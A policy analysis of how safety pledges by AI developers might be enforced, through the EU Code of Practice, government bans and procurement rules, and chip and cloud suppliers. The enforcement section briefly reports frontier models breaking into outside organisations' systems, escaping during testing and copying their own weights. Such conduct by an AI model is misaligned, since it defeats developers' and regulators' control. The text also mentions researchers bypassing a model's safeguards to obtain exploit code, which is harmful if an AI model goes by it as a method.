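A signatory can withdraw at any time, as banks could from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. But a bank that left the alliance had no further obligations under it, while a developer that leaves the Code keeps its legal duties and loses the easier way to show that it has met them. One company's exit also does little to make leaving more attractive to the others.

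### What a non-signatory must do

A developer that does not sign the Code must show by "other adequate means" that it complies with the Act. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the Code. For example, a developer that uses only its own staff to test a model would have to explain why that works as well as outside evaluation.

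The Commission reasons that it will know less about how a company that hasn't signed works, so it may ask that company for more information throughout a model's life, including details of each modification. This is the nearest thing to an outsider penalty in the system. Signing removes the need for a gap analysis and should reduce the number of requests, but it doesn't remove the risk of a fine, which depends on whether a company has broken the law.

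Through the gap analysis, even companies that reject the Code are measured against it. The Commission could go further and use an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, to give the Code "general validity" across the EU. Companies could then no longer avoid the Code by declining to sign.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The large developers that signed at the start are still listed, so the turnover has been among smaller companies.

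| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| All chapters, and the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| All chapters, but not the Seoul commitments | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, WRITER, ServiceNow, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| Not signed | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, among others |

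Meta announced on July 18, 2025, that it would not sign, as Khayat notes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the Code imposes no obligations of its own. If Meta is right, signing adds real burdens, and the Commission's inducements may be too small to offset them. But if the Commission is right, a company that already complies with the Act gives up little by signing, and Meta's refusal needs another explanation. Meta may have wanted to stay free to argue for a narrower reading of the law, which would be awkward after promising to follow the Commission's preferred reading.

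xAI said at the end of July 2025 that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter an overreach. It must therefore demonstrate that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

None of the large Chinese developers has signed, and they have said much less about their reasons than Meta or xAI. The law may partly explain why they have not signed. Many release their models' weights for anyone to download, and the Act exempts providers of such models from most of the documentation duties if the licence is sufficiently free and the model has no systemic risk. The Code therefore has less to simplify for these providers, but the exemption does not cover the most advanced models. A Chinese developer with few staff, assets or customers in Europe may also doubt that the Commission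 could collect a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Shortly before that date, the Commission said that informal talks with providers would remain its first choice and that it might use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

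Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients. The questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor use of their models after release.

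More than 30 companies also had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. If a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to respond.

Pressure grew as more developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On October 9 the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

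Euronews then reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech that the office had begun enforcing the rules, but she did not name either company. Both are full signatories, so signing did not protect them from formal questions after a serious incident. The promise of lighter treatment may still hold, because a non-signatory in the same position might have faced more.

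#### Limits on the Commission's reach

The investigations may also test whether the Act covers the developers' conduct. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped during testing, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act applies more broadly, since they count cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights to another computer among the serious incidents that providers must report. If the lawyers are right, a developer could break the Code's promises during testing without breaking the law.

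The AI Office also has few people for the job. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

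Because its staff is small, the office has good reason to keep its promise of lighter supervision for signatories, which saves work. Its warning that non-signatories will get more requests is less believable, since its staff would have to write those requests and read the answers. A few dozen people could probably watch one large holdout such as Meta closely, but would struggle to do the same for many smaller companies.

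### Did the inducements change anyone's mind?

Many of the important signatories would probably have signed even if the Code had offered a smaller legal benefit. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks and signed the Seoul commitments, which offered no legal benefit. For these companies, the Code's safety chapter mostly required more detail and more contact with a regulator, and the law would have required much of that anyway.

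Of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul or joined later, eight have signed the whole Code and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The other 11 are all three Chinese companies, both from Abu Dhabi, both from South Korea, and four American companies (Inflection AI, Magic, Meta and Nvidia). Fewer companies joined when a regulator would check their work, which fits the trade-off between breadth and depth. But some of the 11 may not offer a relevant model in Europe, in which case they had no compliance to prove and so no reason to sign.

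The inducements are more likely to have influenced Mistral. It had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, yet it signed the whole Code. As a French company, it can hardly avoid EU law, so it benefits more than most companies from an easier way to prove compliance. Its lack of a published framework does not necessarily break the Code. Signatories must send their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if that would help manage the risk.

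xAI's choice is informative because the Commission offered it the same kind of benefit for each chapter. It accepted the offer for safety and refused it for copyright and transparency. The inducements were evidently too weak to outweigh its objections to those two chapters. Its signature on the third may show only that it found the safety chapter acceptable. Nor did signing stop xAI from dropping external testing from its own framework a month later. If xAI nevertheless follows the Code's rules on outside evaluation, the safety chapter has more depth for xAI than its own policy does.

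Meta's refusal to sign the code shows the limits of the inducements more clearly. Meta refused on the day the Commission published its guidelines, perhaps before it could study them. But it has had more than a year to reconsider, and in September 2026 it signed the softer White House Accord. It is evidently willing to sign some safety documents, but simpler dealings with the AI Office have not been enough to persuade it to sign the code.

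#### The code on labelling

A second EU code with the same structure tells companies how to meet the Act's duty to label AI-generated content, which took effect on August 2, 2026. By the next day, the Commission had listed more than 180 signatories, over eight times as many as the General-Purpose AI Code has.

The 180 signatures don't necessarily mean the inducement was stronger. Many more companies offer chatbots or image generators than train general-purpose models, so the signatories could be a smaller share of those eligible. Labelling also costs companies fairly little, and AI companies scored better on it than on any other White House commitment. Still, the comparison suggests that companies will readily sign a code when a law already requires the work and the work is not too burdensome. The timing supports this, since in both cases the Commission could announce a substantial list of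 signatories around the day the legal duties began.

For the most advanced models, the share of developers that have signed matters more than the number. The Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed, which is credible if it means the leading American and European developers, but less credible if it means frontier developers worldwide, including Meta and the Chinese companies.

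### Whether the drafters gave up too much

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with more than 1,400 participants, three rounds of consultation and over 1,600 written submissions. Many of the companies that would have to follow the rules therefore had a say in them. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) describes months of negotiations that ended three weeks before the legal duties took effect, while industry was pressing for a delay.

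Critics can point to the commitments and measurable targets that were lost during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had none of the key performance indicators that an earlier draft had included. It contained 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final safety chapter has ten. A company that must "adequately" test its model has more discretion than one that must run a stated number of tests, and a regulator will find it harder to prove that the company has failed to comply.

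The number of commitments is a poor measure of depth, however, because drafters can merge two into one without reducing the work required. The dropped indicators are a more serious loss, but the drafters also strengthened the reporting requirements. Fixed indicators might also have become outdated within months because models change quickly. The final text still commits signatories to more than the Seoul commitments did, particularly on outside evaluation and incident reports, and it uses "will" where the White House Accord uses "should".

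Any concession that the signatories won in drafting the Code probably also lowers the standard for companies that never signed, such as Meta. Once the Commission has judged the Code adequate, a non-signatory can answer most criticism by showing that it does as much as the Code requires. But the Code also gives the regulator something definite to enforce. The Act's own duties are so general that, without a detailed code, every company could have argued for its own interpretation.

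### Keeping products out of Europe

A developer that dislikes both the Code and the alternative can avoid the duties by not offering its model in the EU, but it then loses its European customers. In the ten-developer example, a developer would accept the precaution as long as access to the EU were worth more than the 2.5 units it could save by staying out. Losing market access is the penalty here, as it was under the Montreal Protocol, except that the EU excludes companies for failing to comply rather than for failing to join.

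The EU has the most leverage over developers that already sell a lot in Europe, and much less over a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home. The Act bases fines on worldwide turnover, with a maximum of 3 per cent for a large company. If the company earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals 12 per cent of a year's European revenue, and the company would almost certainly stay and comply. If it earns only 2 per cent there, the maximum is one and a half times its yearly European revenue, and it might leave if it expected a heavy fine.

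Meta has used this option before. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle both images and text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. This is evidence that a large developer will sometimes hold back a product, but the dispute was mainly about data protection and came a year before the Code, so it doesn't show that the Code has caused any withdrawals. A company can also delay a European launch for a few months, which costs less than leaving and still puts pressure on the regulator.

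Recalling a leading model would hurt Europe as well. European businesses that had built products on it would have to switch, perhaps to a worse one, while their foreign competitors kept using it. The US government might also retaliate against the Commission's decision. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The threat of a recall is therefore most believable for a model that has close substitutes, or after an accident serious enough to make Europeans want the model gone. It is weakest for models whose weights are public, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model.

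Even so, the EU has more influence than the size of its market suggests, because companies usually sell the same model everywhere. A company can easily limit a label or a copyright policy to Europe, but if it tests a model for dangerous capabilities and strengthens its safeguards in order to sell it there, customers elsewhere will probably get the safer version too. The EU has no such influence over a developer that stays out of the European market, though that developer's models can still do harm in Europe.

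## Government bans and procurement exclusions aimed at particular developers

The EU's rules apply to every developer that sells in its market. Governments have also singled out individual developers by banning their products from official devices, blocking downloads of their apps or refusing to buy from them. The Chinese company DeepSeek has faced such measures since early 2025, and Anthropic since early 2026. None of the measures depended on whether the company had joined a safety pledge, and one followed a company's refusal to drop limits on how its model could be used.

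### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and a week later its free chatbot topped Apple's US download chart. Governments soon began restricting it on two legal grounds.

Some governments banned DeepSeek's app from official use but did not stop private citizens from using it. Texas banned the app from state devices on January 31, Taiwan barred public bodies from using it a few days later, and Australia ordered it off federal government systems on February 4. New York and Virginia followed that month, and the Czech Republic in July. Officials mainly feared that Chinese law could compel DeepSeek to hand over users' data.

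Other governments used privacy law, which protects the public as well as officials. On January 30, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on February 15 at the privacy regulator's request. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without users' consent, including prompts that went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28.

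The device bans had little downside for governments, because officials had plenty of other chatbots. They probably did little harm to DeepSeek either, since the app was free and civil servants are a small share of its potential users. The bans also did not prevent use of the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so anyone could run it without sending data to China, and Microsoft and Amazon began offering it on their own clouds the same week the first bans appeared.

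DeepSeek ended its suspension in South Korea by changing how it handled data. It had no comparable way to end the Australian or Taiwanese bans, because it would still be subject to Chinese law. Signing a safety pledge would not have helped either. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and eight months later the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist for allegedly aiding China's military.

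### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible.

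Both restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. The restrictions had been in place when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.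 About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defense.

#### The cost to each side

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would make it lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

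The exclusion also caused problems for the government. The Pentagon had to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, and trade associations said that contractors had to rebuild products that relied on it. Officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's models. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a June report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

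#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, a federal judge suspended the measures in March and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond before acting, and had no statutory power to forbid contractors from having unrelated dealings with the company.

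The Washington case concerned a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

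The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

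#### Could Anthropic have avoided the penalty?

Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting his terms. The D.C. Circuit also called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract said. The US District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have been enough to avoid the designation.

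Other developers will draw different lessons depending on why they think the government acted against Anthropic. If it was responding to Anthropic's public criticism, a quieter company might be able to keep similar restrictions. If it was responding to the refusal, keeping such restrictions is itself dangerous. If it acted out of distrust, a company cannot know what would restore the government's confidence.

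### The June order on foreign access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

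The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the order probably rested on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Just Security also found it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic.

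Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government has not publicly explained why it treated the finding as grounds for a shutdown.

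This time the company could get the order lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let a small group of US organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

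The order weakened the protection of critical software, because the defenders who had been using Mythos to secure it lost access for two weeks. In return, the government got a stronger safeguard, and Anthropic offered earlier access for government testers, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also promised to work with its rivals on a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common way to rate safeguard bypasses.

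A government penalty can therefore move a developer towards a common standard within weeks. But the order, which Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* classifies as "firm-specific", put no pressure on other companies whose models could do the same things. A company that had refused to discuss any common standard would have lost nothing, and might have gained customers while Fable was unavailable.

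### Why the trigger matters

Suppose four of the ten developers have joined a pledge, and a government can impose a loss of 3 units on a fifth. Whether the fifth developer joins depends on what triggers the loss.

| When the penalty applies | Fifth developer's payoff if it joins | Its payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.5 | 4 |
| Only if it stays out | 1.5 | 1 |
| Whether or not it joins | −1.5 | 1 |
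| Only if it joins | −1.5 | 4 |

A penalty makes joining the better choice only if a developer can avoid it by joining. A ban based on nationality applies whether or not the developer joins, so the developer is poorer but still gains 2.5 units by staying out. The bans on using DeepSeek's app on official devices were of this kind.

Such a ban can still help a pledge indirectly. If it keeps an outsider's products out of the signatories' main markets, the signatories lose less business by taking precautions. But the ban may also convince Chinese developers that nothing they do about safety will change how foreign governments treat them.

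The Pentagon's demand resembles the case in the last row if a pledge limits how customers may use a model. Suppose developers had jointly promised not to supply AI for lethal autonomous weapons. A signatory that kept the promise would risk exclusion from defence work, while an outsider could accept the Pentagon's terms and take the business. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

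The threat to safety pledges is limited because the Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting lawful military uses, while most of the pledges that developers have signed since 2023 concern testing, security and disclosure. A military customer would probably welcome a promise to protect model weights from theft. But a developer that promised to delay a dangerous model could face the same conflict if the military wanted that model urgently.

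### Putting safety into purchasing rules

A government could instead announce in advance that it will buy only from developers that follow certain safety practices. Unlike the measures against DeepSeek and Anthropic, such a rule would apply to every supplier, and each could qualify by adopting those practices.

US agencies already set many conditions for the AI they buy:

- **Security:** cloud services generally need authorisation through a federal programme called FedRAMP. Claude received its highest level for unclassified work in June 2025.
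- **Risky uses:** White House guidance from April 2025 requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, and to monitor it afterwards.
- **Political neutrality:** a July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms can have to pay for the cost of removing its model.
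- **Military use:** in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause.

States set conditions too. California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before they buy it, and require suppliers to disclose when their products contain it. Most of these rules concern the product or how an agency uses it, so a supplier could satisfy them while testing its most advanced internal models carelessly. To support a frontier safety pledge, a purchasing rule would have to cover the developer's wider conduct.

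Under the Texas law that helped drive banks out of their climate alliance, the state considers how a company treats its other customers when deciding whether to do business with it. A state could use the same power to reward members of a pledge.

#### How much public contracts are worth

Leading developers get only a small part of their income directly from government. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 2 per cent of its reported 2025 revenue. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, presumably because they valued gaining government users more than the immediate revenue.

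If losing government contracts cost a developer 2 per cent of its revenue, it would accept a precaution that cost 1 per cent but not one that cost 5 per cent. Purchasing rules could therefore persuade developers to accept outside audits or incident reporting more easily than a long pause.

Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars, mostly because of the effect on other customers. A rule that restricted which AI contractors use outside defence work would be a much larger penalty, but the San Francisco ruling suggests that the Pentagon would need new legislation to impose one. Congress has passed such a law before. Since 2020, federal agencies have generally been barred from contracting with any company that uses certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, even in work unrelated to the contract.

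#### Legal limits

Requiring suppliers to sign a particular pledge would be legally risky. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, whose parties include the United States, the EU and Japan, governments may set only conditions that are essential to ensure bidders can do the job. A pledge requirement would be hard to defend under that rule, while a requirement that the model pass certain tests is closer to an ordinary technical specification. The agreement has an exception for national security. China has not joined the agreement, so DeepSeek could not rely on it.

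EU law also distinguishes between requiring a standard and requiring a particular label. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled against the Netherlands because a Dutch province had asked suppliers for coffee with particular organic and fair-trade labels. The province could have asked for the standards behind the labels, but it would have had to accept other proof that a product met them. Conditions must also relate to what the government is buying, so a public body could more easily demand tests of the model it uses than a company-wide promise about future models.

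The US Constitution also limits such measures. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of funding. Developers could raise the same objection to being required to endorse a pledge. State measures could also conflict with federal policy. In 2000 the court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. The EU and Japan had also challenged that law at the World Trade Organization.

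A purchasing rule could avoid much of this trouble by requiring the practices themselves and accepting pledge membership as one form of evidence, as with the EU Code. A developer that took every precaution but refused to sign could then keep its contracts. The Montreal Protocol made a similar exception to its trade restrictions for countries that complied without joining.

### Would governments give up the best model?

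Governments want the most capable AI, particularly for defence, and may not enforce a rule that deprives them of it. The developer with the best model would then have the least to fear from the rule, although its conduct may matter most. The US government's dealings with Anthropic support this objection. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened to ban it, and parts of the government sought Anthropic's newest model within weeks of the ban.

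But the Pentagon did carry out its threat and has spent months defending that decision in court, so officials will sometimes give up a leading model when they care enough about the reason. So far that reason has been control over military decisions, not safety. Officials can also be stricter when several suppliers offer good enough models. Most office work does not need the best model, and a rule could allow exceptions for the few tasks that do, provided officials had to justify each one.

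A general rule is also easier to enforce than a threat against one supplier. If officials announce the rule a year ahead, developers can comply before agencies come to depend on their models. If complying costs less than the contracts are worth, few developers will refuse, so the government will rarely have to go without a model it wants.

Political control of purchasing is harder to overcome. The April 2025 guidance on risky uses replaced rules that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. The neutrality order and the "any lawful use" clause both reflect one administration's priorities. Before accepting years of costly precautions, a developer would have to consider whether the next government would still reward them, or even exclude the developer for keeping them.

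## Chip makers and cloud companies as enforcers

A frontier developer can survive without government contracts but not without chips. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market prospectus that it needed "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, an analysis of the filing by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The companies that supply this computing could therefore impose a far larger outsider penalty than most purchasing rules.

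Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply developers that haven't signed the pledge, which would be the closest AI counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with non-members. In both cases, a few producers make physical goods that outsiders need. But the protocol required its members to apply the bans. Chip makers and cloud companies have no such duty, and several of them compete with the developers they would have to cut off.

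### From chip-making machines to data centres

Most of the supply chain information in the table comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The figure for data centres comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
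|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which etch the smallest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | One supplier |
| Manufacture of AI processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all, in a couple of plants |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Three companies dominate |
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by other US companies | Mostly Nvidia |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025 |

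The five data-centre owners held 63 per cent at the start of 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone owns around 25 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent.

Companies early in the supply chain can affect more developers but are less able to target a single one. ASML sells machines to chip factories and has no dealings with the developers that use the chips. Nvidia knows which cloud companies buy its chips, but not necessarily who rents them. About three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips it designed itself, so Nvidia's refusal to sell to Google would not affect most of it. A cloud company knows its customers and can close a single account, but it cannot cut off a developer that owns its data centres.

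### How a cut-off would work

In 2024 the researcher Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers do and act against those that break the rules. To enforce a pledge in this way, a cloud company would need to go through several steps:

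1. The pledge's organisers publish a register of signatories, and of outsiders that follow the same practices without signing.
2. The cloud company identifies who controls each large account and checks the register.
3. Its contracts make a place on the register a condition of service and state how much notice a customer will get.
4. If a customer loses its place, the company first refuses it new capacity, then stops its training runs, and only later cuts off the models that serve the public.
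5. The customer can appeal to someone who does not work for the cloud company, ideally before the last step.

The second step is possible even if the cloud company cannot see what its customers are computing, because it knows how many chips they rent and for how long. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of its top speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and a cloud company could demand identification for any order of that size. A developer could evade the check by splitting its order among several cloud companies or using shell companies, unless the cloud companies shared their records.

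In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a scheme like this even to enforce its existing policies.

Suspending a developer by mistake would be harmful. *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) reports that Railway, which hosts other businesses' software, blamed Google for "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status". The suspension caused a major outage. Wrongly suspending a frontier developer could disrupt many more businesses, so notice and a chance to appeal matter for the developer's customers as well as for the developer.

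#### SpaceX's condition

One compute provider has already claimed the power to withdraw compute from an AI developer. In May 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent a data centre to Anthropic. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that it would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps". Musk added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this condition did not appear in the press release, and Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

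SpaceX may not need the condition. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk describes a 180-day lease that either side can cancel after that with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors reads the filing as letting SpaceX give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on another from March. An ordinary cancellation clause lets a provider drop a customer without proving that the customer did anything dangerous. This makes enforcing a pledge easy but unreliable, since Anthropic could keep every safety promise and still lose its chips to a rival.

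### A coalition that need not include everyone

MIRI argues that a coalition of states could stop dangerous AI development even in countries that refuse to join. Under its proposed treaty, members would gather their advanced chips into monitored data centres. They would deny outsiders chips, chip-making equipment and cloud access, and ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Members would also bar their own citizens from helping with banned research anywhere. To encourage outsiders to join, the coalition would give members access to its computing power for approved uses.

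The argument holds even if outsiders keep the chips they have. Those chips would wear out and become obsolete, and outsiders could not easily replace them. Even before then, the chips would matter less if everyone else kept adding more. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If an outsider held 5 per cent of the total and could buy no more while everyone else's stock tripled each year, its share would fall below 2 per cent after one year and to about 0.6 per cent after two.

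MIRI thinks outsiders would find it "virtually impossible" to make the best chips, but this assumes a coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies. The two countries with the strongest reasons to race would therefore have to join before denying chips to outsiders was fully effective. This amounts to a minimum participation clause that requires both countries, and chip denial alone would not make either of them sign.

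MIRI also accepts that a single reckless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's restraint. Its proposed treaty therefore lets members go beyond trade measures and escalate to cyberattacks and to seizing or disabling hardware. Companies could not include such threats in a pledge, but they could still learn from the proposal that a pledge backed by the main suppliers may not need every developer's consent.

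Suppliers would still have to know where the chips went. In *Part III* of a study of hardware safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Each chip would also carry a small tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the chip had been used. Inspectors would test a random sample. Examining one device in every thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of computing power would escape the system, but they expect it to cover the most powerful models.

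### The record of US export controls

Since 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Like the bans on DeepSeek's app, these controls give Chinese developers no reason to join a pledge, but they show how far a government can deny computing power to determined buyers.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay calling for tighter controls, describes two ways round them. The first is smuggling. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The second is renting the chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls do not prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not remote access to them. A pledge that denied chips to outsiders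 but did not require cloud companies to check their customers would have the same gap.

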